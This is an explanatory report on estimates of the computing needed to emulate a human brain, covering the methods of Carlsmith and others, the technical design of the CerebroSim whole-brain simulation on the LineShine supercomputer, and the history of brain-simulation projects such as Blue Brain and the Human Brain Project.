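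Participants at their 2007 workshop in Oxford took an informal poll on where that scale lies. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s as printed. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models. Two others thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4, and capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

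The poll is weak evidence because the organisers had invited people interested in brain emulation, which Carlsmith points out probably affected the answers. But the suggestion about early emulations is useful for forecasting. Researchers who don't yet know which details they can omit may have to include too many, so the first emulation could need far more computing than later ones.

### Estimates based on the brain's useful work

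Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided the question of how much detail an emulation needs by starting with the retina, a part of the brain whose function he understood. The retina does the first stage of visual processing, detecting features such as edges and motion. From experience with computer vision, Moravec estimated in 1988 that a program would need about 10^9 calculations per second to do the same job. He scaled this up by the brain's size relative to the retina and got about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar calculation in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14.

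The method's accuracy depends on how closely the rest of the brain resembles the retina, and on the estimate for the retina itself. Carlsmith describes later neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells quite accurately, some of which need 10 million or more FLOP/s per cell. The optic nerve carries the output of about a million cells, so if each needed its own network of that size, one retina would take at least 10^13 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these results little weight because the networks could probably share much of the computation, and smaller ones might predict the firing as well.

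In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to simulate a person and to match the brain's functions. For the simulation, he counted 10^14 connections, each able to transmit a signal every five milliseconds, and rounded the total to 10^16 transmissions a second. At 1,000 calculations per transmission, that comes to 10^19 calculations a second. He thought matching the brain's functions would take much less. A simulation of 10,000 cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, had required 10^8 calculations a second, which scales to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Work on how the brain locates sounds suggested 10^14. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil took 10^16 to be sufficient for functional equivalence. That is a thousandth of his estimate for simulating a person, so accounts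 that quote only one of the two numbers can misrepresent how much computing he thought was needed.

AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared how fast brains and computers move information, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network. One spike crossing one synapse counts as one edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second through each, the brain's rate is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The computers in AI Impacts' small sample had about 1.7 billion TEPS per teraflop. A brain with the same ratio would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

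That conversion amounts to about 600 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. The sampled computers had that much arithmetic available, but the method doesn't show that a brain uses it, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio applies to brains. The estimate may be a good guide to the brain's communication, but it is a weak guide to its arithmetic.

### Carlsmith's four methods

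Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted estimates of the brain's computing power for its AI forecasts. He consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He compares this to working out how many bricks are enough for a bridge by studying an existing one. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

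Carlsmith's main method is to estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. A process inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out most of what happens inside. Carlsmith makes separate estimates for spikes crossing synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, for learning, and for other kinds of signal. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

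Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate. He takes estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low. He only briefly discusses the communication method, which is the kind of comparison AI Impacts made.

The fourth method sets a ceiling using physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

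20 W ÷ (3 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most about 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Sandberg put the limit at 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016. Carlsmith finds the argument that the brain needs no more than this persuasive but not airtight, because a computer could in principle avoid erasing bits.

The ceiling also explains why the roadmap's deeper levels need so much computing. Levels 6 to 10 need 10^25 FLOP/s or more, over a thousand times what the brain could perform if the argument holds. Those figures measure how hard it is for a digital computer to calculate what molecules do by themselves, not how much information processing the brain does.

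Combining the methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more open to low estimates than most. He also assumes that memory and communication don't limit the arithmetic, though they often do in real computers.

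### The same synapses, counted per spike and per time step

A brain with 10^11 neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron has 10^14 synapses. If each neuron fires once a second on average, and each spike crossing a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, simulating the synapses takes 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. One operation would be enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same calculation gives his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

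Now suppose the program updates every synapse at regular intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived:

| When the program updates a synapse | 1 operation per update | 100 operations per update |
|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives, once a second on average | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Every millisecond | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

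The number of synapses and their activity are the same in every row. At the shortest time step, the program does 10,000 updates for each spike that arrives. The choice of how often to update also explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's level 4, since both describe spiking networks. With 10^15 synapses and 10 operations per update, updating every millisecond takes 10^19 FLOP/s, while updating once per spike takes 10^16.

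A program can skip the time steps in which no spikes arrive only if it can calculate the state at the end of them directly. This is possible for an integrate-and-fire neuron, because a voltage V₀ left alone for a time t decays to V_rest + (V₀ − V_rest)e^(−t/τ). There may be no such formula for a synapse whose internal chemistry keeps changing.

Many simulators compromise by updating neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrive. In a simplified form of the cost formula that Sandberg and Bostrom quote,

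operations per second = a·N/Δt + b·F·N·p,

where N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron for one step takes a operations, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes b. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron model takes 13 operations per millisecond. With that model, the neurons of the example brain need 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while the synapses need only 10^14 at one operation per spike. With single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the first term rises to 1.2 × 10^17. The neurons then dominate the cost even though there are a thousand times fewer of them than synapses.

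The computing needed to simulate synapses also rises in proportion to the firing rate. Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations a second assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the neurons of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally receives, and that the true average there is about 0.16. Estimates that rely on rates near 100 are therefore probably too high by a factor of at least fifty.

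Not all of the operations need 64-bit precision. A study that Carlsmith cites found that the strength of a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, enough for about 26 distinguishable values, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. If so, the relevant speed is a machine's 8-bit speed, provided that it can fetch synapse data from memory fast enough to keep up. The level 5 equations may need more precision.

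### Computation inside neurons

All the lower estimates treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching extensions that can process signals before passing them on. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) uses synapse counts and firing rates to estimate 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly and 10^10 for a honeybee. But it argues that this method ignores everything inside the neuron, and that integrate-and-fire models are almost certainly too simple to be realistic.

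The strongest evidence Carlsmith cites for this objection comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

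Carlsmith doubts that the brain needs this much. The researchers thought someone might find a smaller network, and they had set theirs the demanding task of predicting voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The network's ability to predict a neuron also doesn't mean the neuron can do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do everything that a supercomputer predicting it can. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated, which suggests that reproducing a neuron's signals can take much less computing than reproducing its currents.

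Carlsmith credits another reply, based on the shape of dendrites, to Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. If a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 operations, it uses 1,010 operations in total. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and combining the results in the cell body raises the total to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more junctions than inputs, and even at that limit the total is only about eleven times the point neuron's.

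This reply is much stronger if the program processes every input at every step. If it does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each spiking once a second, receives about one spike per millisecond. Computing 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 operations each, would then take about 1,000 operations, compared with one in the simple model. The tree argument therefore limits the computation dendrites add when every input is processed at every step, but Carlsmith's low estimates assume arithmetic only when spikes arrive. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

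### Learning and glia

An emulation that couldn't change its synapses couldn't form long-term memories, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom compare to severe amnesia. The amount of computing needed for learning depends on the rule the brain uses, which nobody knows, but Carlsmith collected estimates for several candidates. Rules that strengthen a synapse when the neurons on either side fire together take perhaps three to five operations per update. Training by gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, roughly doubles the computing needed to run a network, and models in which each synapse has several interacting variables might multiply it by 2 to 30. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 operations per spike would cover learning too, so his overall range stays the same.

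Energy use provides some evidence that learning would not much more than double the total computation, since more than half of the energy used in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling between neurons. This assumes that computation is proportional to energy use. That need not be true in a simulation, because a chemical reaction that uses almost no energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to model. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses.

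Modelling how synapses change is harder for an emulation than for a machine that only has to learn as well as a human. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom think that many may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs, and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most observed behaviour. They leave open whether a model would also have to track gene activity. The relevant processes take minutes to hours, so a program that tracked them could update them much less often than voltages.

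Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also process some information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track how often the animal's movements fail and eventually make it stop trying. Glia therefore matter, but simulating them may not take much computing. Current counts suggest about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as textbooks used to say, and most of their signals take seconds. Some astrocytes respond in little more than a tenth of a second, so they would still need some computing. Carlsmith argues similarly about neuropeptides, chemical signals that spread slowly to many cells at once. A neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them.

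These replies are more convincing for programs that do useful work than for emulations. A program meant to match human performance can replace a slow chemical signal with one variable if the result is good enough. An emulation of a particular person must also reproduce whatever part of that chemistry stores the person's memories and habits, and nobody knows how large that part is.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

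Zanichelli and colleagues set out to update the 2008 roadmap, releasing a preprint in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. Sandberg called it the most useful quantitative update he had seen. They still describe hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" because the necessary level of detail is unknown. They count operations from the numbers of neurons and synapses, and estimate only the computing needed to run an emulation, not the computing needed to fit it to data.

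Estimates for useful work have also changed little. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It uses the figure as a unit of comparison and notes that computing speed alone would not reproduce a mind.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an experiment that could narrow the range by simulating a small nervous system in as much detail as possible, then removing detail until its behaviour changes. An obvious subject is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring diagram published in 1986. At the time of Carlsmith's report, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main reason.

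## How a brain-size simulation uses a supercomputer

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou released a preprint about CerebroSim, the program that simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. The preprint gives an unusually detailed account of how the simulation used the computer's time and memory. An earlier Chinese project, which *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes, had already simulated 86 billion neurons, with about half as many synapses as CerebroSim. In October 2026 the Emirati news agency WAM reported a claim of 100 billion neurons on another Chinese machine, in *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026).

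The program sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the processors it ran on. Estimates that count only arithmetic, such as Carlsmith's and most of those in the 2008 roadmap, therefore leave out much of what a brain simulation requires of a computer.

### The model

The small volumes in CerebroSim's model are voxels, the units of a brain scan. Feng and colleagues gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. They based the connections on diffusion-weighted imaging, a scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. The scan gives a connection strength for every pair of voxels, and they divided each strength by the sending voxel's total to get a probability. For example, a voxel with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 to three others sends them 60, 30 and 10 percent of its outgoing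 connections.

The model is much coarser outside the cortex. The cortex has 18,432 voxels with about 870,000 neurons each, while the other 70 billion neurons share 1,536 voxels, or about 46 million neurons per voxel. Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, which has its own very regular wiring, but the preprint describes only one kind of local circuit for all voxels.

Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that receives random background input as well as spikes from other neurons. The program draws the strengths and delays of the synapses from normal distributions, and the strengths never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. Feng and colleagues say they left out learning because there isn't enough biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

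### Dividing the neurons among processors

CerebroSim used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, each of which is a computer with its own memory and 608 cores. The number of cortical voxels was also 18,432, which may be a coincidence. Each node ran 16 copies of the program, called processes, for a total of 294,912. On average, a process handled about 290,000 neurons and 340 million synapses.

A process can't read another process's memory, so spikes must travel between processes as messages. Simulators usually keep each synapse in the same process as the neuron that receives its signal. A neuron with a thousand targets in another process then has to send only one short message containing its ID number, and the receiving process looks up the targets.

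*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes how spikes travel between processes in a version of NEST, a widely used brain simulator, that runs on graphics processors. Each process keeps an "image" of every outside neuron that connects to its own neurons. The image is an entry in the local connection table and has no voltage to update. When a message arrives that the outside neuron has fired, the process passes the spike on through the image's local connections.

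The best way to divide the neurons depends on the network. The standard version of NEST assigns them to the processes in turn, which spreads the work evenly if all parts of the network are equally active. But it separates neighbouring neurons, which in a real brain are the most likely to be connected. Keeping neighbours together reduces the number of messages but may overload the processes that hold the busiest regions.

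### One time step

Once the network is in place, the program repeats the same loop for every time step:

1. Each process updates the voltages of its own neurons.
2. It finds the neurons whose voltage has crossed the threshold, records a spike for each and resets them.
3. It looks up which processes hold the targets of those neurons and sends them the neurons' numbers.
4. Each receiving process finds the matching synapses and adds their strengths to the future input of the target neurons.
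5. When all the spikes needed for the next step have arrived, the clock moves forward.

The voltage update solves the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I. If the input current I stays constant during a step of length Δt, the exact solution is

V(t + Δt) = V_rest + R·I + (V(t) − V_rest − R·I) e^(−Δt/τ).

Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. An input with R·I = 20 millivolts pulls its voltage towards −45. In each step of 0.1 milliseconds the voltage covers about 1 percent of the remaining distance, so it reaches the threshold after 139 steps, or about 14 milliseconds. With R·I = 14 millivolts, the voltage would settle at −51 and the neuron would never fire. Each update takes only a few operations, because the program can calculate the exponential once and reuse it.

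Step 4 must account for the delay at each synapse. A common method is to give every neuron a ring of memory slots, one for each of the next few hundred time steps. If a spike has a delay of 76 steps, the program adds the synapse's strength to the slot 76 places ahead. When the simulation reaches that slot, the program uses the total as the neuron's input and then empties the slot for reuse.

Many cores may try to do step 4 at the same time. If two cores read the same slot, add their own spikes and write back the results, one of the spikes is lost. Programs can prevent this by locking the slot during each update, but then cores have to wait for one another. In CerebroSim, each thread (a stream of instructions running on a core) has its own set of neurons. It scans all the spikes that have reached the process and applies only those aimed at its own neurons. The threads read more data this way,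 but they don't have to wait for locks.

### Sending billions of small messages

Golosio and colleagues call the exchange of spikes the main bottleneck when a large network of simple neurons runs on many computers. CerebroSim's messages average only 357 bytes, while LineShine's network approaches full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending the messages separately would use about 4.4 percent of the available bandwidth. The average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others, and the most widely connected one sends them to nearly 92,000. If every process sent one message to each of its targets, there would be about 5.6 billion messages.

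Standard communication software handles this badly. One option sends every spike to every process, which then discards the ones it doesn't need. CerebroSim instead passes messages along fixed routes through intermediate processes, which combine messages going in the same direction. The best layout in the tests was a three-dimensional grid in which each process exchanges data directly only with processes on the same grid lines. If the 294,912 processes formed a cube, each would exchange data directly with about 200 others instead of 19,000, and a message would need at most three hops.

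The program also uses the brain's own delays. On average, a spike is due at its target 76 steps after the neuron fires, so it can travel while the processors do other work. CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are needed immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. The target neurons still receive them at the right step. Together, the routing and the early sending made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than a version using standard communication software.

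### Scaling from part of a brain to all of it

Feng and colleagues tested the program's weak scaling by increasing the network size and the number of nodes together, so that each node always had the same amount of work. From 144 nodes to 18,432, computation time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Efficiency fell to 91 percent because the program couldn't overlap all of its communication with computation, and to 77 percent when the time to set up and close the simulation was included.

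The strong-scaling test kept the network the same size and added nodes to make the simulation run faster. The speedups below are calculated from the reported efficiency figures.

| Network | Nodes | Increase in nodes | Efficiency | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a brain | 576 to 9,216 | 16 times | 90% | 14.4 times |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4 times | 93% | 3.7 times |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 8 times | 71% | 5.7 times |
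| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4 times | 94% | 3.8 times |

In the half-brain simulation, the last doubling of nodes, from 9,216 to 18,432, increased speed only about 1.5 times, because each node had too little computation left to hide the time spent on communication. A whole brain on 36,864 nodes would have the same number of neurons per node, so it would probably have the same problem. This suggests that a supercomputer twice the size of LineShine, built from the same parts, would run this model less than twice as fast.

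### The missing real-time factor

The preprint doesn't state how much biological time the simulation covered, so its real-time factor can't be calculated. The weak-scaling figures imply that the main phase took at least 3,150 seconds on the full set of nodes. If the simulation covered one second of brain activity, the real-time factor was at least 3,000, and if it covered a minute, at least 50.

The length of a time step is also missing, although the delays give a clue. The longest delay is 354 steps, so with steps of a millisecond, some spikes would take more than a third of a second to arrive, which is too slow for most connections in the brain. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a common choice, the longest delay would be 35 milliseconds and the average 7.6, which is much more plausible. The number of steps is still unknown.

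The simulated time can't be calculated from the number of operations either. At 24.44 petaflops for 3,150 seconds, the program performed about 900 million operations per neuron. An integrate-and-fire update takes about five operations, so with 0.1-millisecond steps this would be enough for roughly five hours of brain activity. The simulation would then have run more than five times faster than real time, which the group would surely have announced. The program must therefore do a lot of extra arithmetic, perhaps to generate random input, but there is no way to tell how much.

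Other large simulations do report their speed. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, IBM's Compass simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses at 388 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, at about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. At hundreds of times slower than real time, a simulated day would take most of a year or longer, which makes a brain-size network much less useful for studying learning or behaviour.

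### One percent of peak speed

Each LineShine node has a theoretical peak of 120.6 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so the 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.22 exaflops. CerebroSim's 24.44 petaflops is 1.1 percent of that, whereas the full machine reaches about 80 percent of its peak on the Linpack benchmark. CerebroSim's speed is much closer to the 22 petaflops that LineShine reaches on HPCG, a data-heavy benchmark.

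The low figure is mostly due to memory. A node can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its fastest memory, so it would have to perform 15 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Delivering a spike to a synapse can take just one addition, but the program has to read the synapse's whole record first. If the record takes 12 bytes, a node reading at full speed can deliver about 670 billion spikes a second, which uses only 0.6 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Actual delivery is slower, because the records for different neurons are scattered through memory and only a few neurons are active in any step.

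Feng and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping the synapses and their index in the fastest memory. The program also fetches the next synapse while working on the current one. Fetching further ahead slowed the program because much of the extra data was not needed.

The roadmap's estimate for a spiking network was 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10^19 with its arithmetic corrected. A program that reaches 1.1 percent of peak would need a machine with a peak of about 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP/s to perform that many operations in real time. Faster memory would probably speed up CerebroSim, but faster arithmetic units would make little difference. Arithmetic speed matters more for more detailed neuron models, because their equations for ion channels and branches take many more operations per neuron.

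### Memory for 100 trillion synapses

A stored synapse needs at least the number of its target neuron, its strength and its delay. In a typical layout this takes 12 to 16 bytes, so

10^14 synapses × 12 to 16 bytes = 1.2 to 1.6 petabytes.

The program also needs an index to find the synapses of each neuron that fires. A simple index has an entry for every neuron in the network, even those with no targets in the process that holds the index. At eight bytes per entry, an index of 86 billion neurons takes 688 gigabytes, and each of the 294,912 processes would need its own. A LineShine process has only about 36 gigabytes of memory in total. CerebroSim solves this by indexing only neurons that have at least one target in the same process.

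Memory also sets the minimum size of the machine. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to run the whole brain, although fewer could have done the arithmetic more slowly. At 576 gigabytes each, those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or about 27 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues estimate that their very different program could fit 35 trillion connections on 13,824 graphics processors with 64 gigabytes each, or about 25 bytes per connection. Both figures count all available memory, including indexes, message buffers and unused space.

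Most supercomputers of the early 2020s would have struggled to hold a network of this size in memory, but LineShine has more than enough. The 18,432 nodes used in the largest run together have 10.6 petabytes of memory, or 106 bytes per synapse. This is enough to store every synapse with several extra variables for learning, so a lack of memory can't be why the model leaves learning out. Each node has only 64 gigabytes of the fastest memory, slightly less than the 65 gigabytes its share of the synapses would take at 12 bytes each.

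### Regenerating synapses from a seed

CerebroSim regenerates synapses instead of storing them. It does this with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's number and a few other values, then uses the series to choose the targets, strengths and delays of the neuron's synapses. Because the same seed always gives the same series, the neuron gets the same synapses each time it fires.

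Feng and colleagues measured the memory savings on 144 nodes with 0.78 percent of the brain's regions. The smaller index reduced memory use to 65.0 percent of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses reduced it further, to 21.8 percent. These percentages may not apply to a whole brain. The baseline's simple index grows with the total number of neurons, so replacing it should save more at full scale.

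Regeneration saves memory by doing more arithmetic, which makes sense on a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle. The group designed its random-number generator around LineShine's matrix hardware, which multiplies blocks of numbers at once, and reports almost no effect on total running time.

The preprint does not make clear whether the whole-brain run stored its synapses or regenerated them. The 4,608-node minimum suggests that at least the smallest run stored them. Half as many nodes would have had 1.33 petabytes of memory, too little for stored synapses and their index but probably enough for regenerated ones.

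The method works only for synapses whose strengths don't change. Once experience has changed a synapse's strength, the original seed gives the wrong value, and the program would have to store the new strength or replay everything that changed it. It could still regenerate the wiring and store only the strengths, which would take 400 terabytes at four bytes each, or 100 terabytes at one byte. The strengths would fit easily on LineShine, but regenerating the wiring wouldn't work for a measured connectome.

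### The simulated activity

Feng and colleagues present two raster plots, which mark each spike with a dot, as evidence of what the network does. The plots cover 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million in the model, from four voxels in the part of the cortex that processes touch. In the plot representing a healthy brain, the neurons fire steadily and mostly out of step with one another. In the plot representing a brain with epilepsy, excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters, while inhibitory neurons keep a fairly steady rhythm that no longer follows the changes in excitation.

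The plots show that the program can produce stable activity and that the pattern changes with the model's condition, but they are weak evidence that the model behaves like a brain. Much smaller networks of integrate-and-fire neurons also produce steady, irregular firing, and the preprint doesn't compare the plots with recordings from healthy people or patients. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't yet match the signals from functional brain scans, which track blood flow. They expect better models of the link between spikes and blood flow to help. Until then, their claim that CerebroSim makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders is mainly a claim about computing speed. The simulation didn't reproduce any individual's brain, and it had no body, senses or task.

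The performance figures also come only from the group that built the program, which includes LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu. No other group appears to have checked them. The closest thing to an independent opinion is a comment on a similar simulation planned in Germany. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Nowotny knows the technique well, since he and James Knight had earlier used regenerated synapses to fit larger networks onto a single graphics processor.

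## Brain-simulation projects, their target dates and their results

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. Nobody has done so. The largest simulations with neurons as detailed as he wanted are about the size of a mouse's cortex, which has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Networks of much simpler neurons exceeded the human brain's neuron count in 2012.

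### Blue Brain and the ten-year promise

Markram had founded the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to simulate brain tissue from the bottom up. His team recorded the electrical behaviour of neurons from young rats and traced their branches. They divided each model neuron into compartments with their own ion channels, which is level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. They then placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close enough to touch. Their first target was a cortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and they were simulating one on an IBM Blue Gene before the Oxford talk. The project planned to simulate a whole rat brain in 2014 and a human brain in 2023, the latter four years later than the talk implied.

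In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A later model had 4.2 million neurons and covered much of the cortex that processes touch. A whole rat brain has about 200 million neurons. The project closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a whole rat brain at this level of detail.

### IBM's "cat" and the dispute over it

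Four months after Markram's talk, an IBM group led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulated network larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. It ran several hundred times slower than real time on Dawn, a Blue Gene supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore with 147,456 processors. The simulation filled the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, about 16 bytes per synapse. One of Modha's co-authors was Horst Simon, who later bet that no computer would reach exascale by 2020.

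Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the claim was a "hoax". IBM had used point neurons, which have no branches, and he argued that a network of them was far less complex than a cat's brain, however many it contained. He was right that the network couldn't do what a cat's brain does. But IBM had claimed only to exceed the scale of the cat cortex, which it did, and Blue Brain's far more detailed column had about 1/160,000 as many neurons as IBM's network. IBM used its computing power to simulate more neurons, while Blue Brain used its own to simulate each neuron in more detail, and newspapers described both as simulating a brain.

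In 2012 Modha's group ran a much larger simulation on Sequoia, a 16-petaflop machine at Livermore. It had 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses. Each second of activity took about 26 minutes to compute. The group wanted to test the design of a brain-inspired chip, later called TrueNorth, so the program imitated two billion of the chip's processing cores, each with 256 very simple neurons. This time IBM said explicitly that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

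The 2012 run simulated a brain-size network on a machine with less than one fiftieth of an exaflop. A network of that size therefore did not require exascale computing, as long as the neurons were simple and the simulation could run slowly.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research flagships, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Markram had described the project's goal as a complete simulation of the human brain and compared the finished instrument to a flight simulator. A Wired profile, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We Should Build a Supercomputer Replica of the Human Brain*, reports his claim that the project could simulate all 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion connections between them. He thought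 only a lack of ambition kept scientists from understanding the brain.

The supercomputing centre at Jülich, in Germany, was responsible for the Human Brain Project's hardware. In Computer & Automation's *Insight into the Human Brain Project*, the centre's director, Thomas Lippert, promised faster computers for increasingly detailed brain models and expected those models to inspire new ways of processing data. The plan was to build a machine of about 50 petaflops first, then an exascale machine in the early 2020s to simulate the whole brain.

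The project ran into trouble within a year, long before hardware could have become a problem. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott it, and over 800 eventually signed. The immediate cause was a decision to drop most of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. The signatories also objected to the project's governance and its narrow focus on bottom-up simulation. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of simulating the human brain on a large scale "radically premature".

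In March 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, including the complaint that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. The three-man executive board, which included Markram, had already agreed to dissolve. Under new leadership, the project turned to building shared tools and data for neuroscientists. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, became its scientific director in 2016.

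The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without producing a simulated human brain, a goal it had dropped years earlier. It had cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly two thirds. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform for sharing data and models. Its researchers also built region-level models of whole brains, which doctors in France were testing as a guide for epilepsy surgery. These models represent the average activity of large groups of neurons and can be fitted to a patient's scans, so they may well be more useful in a hospital than a network of individual neurons would be.

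Jülich got its exascale computer, JUPITER, which reached an exaflop two years after the Human Brain Project ended. But it serves all of European science and was not built for the project.

### Human-size networks on Fugaku and at Fudan

Jun Igarashi's group at RIKEN, which operates Fugaku, came next. RIKEN Center for Computational Science's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes the group's network of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, first presented in 2022. The network covers the cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain). It produced rhythms in the same frequency bands as two of the waves doctors record from resting brains. RIKEN calls this the first human-scale simulation. IBM had simulated far more neurons ten years earlier, so the claim holds only if a human-scale simulation must also resemble the brain's anatomy.

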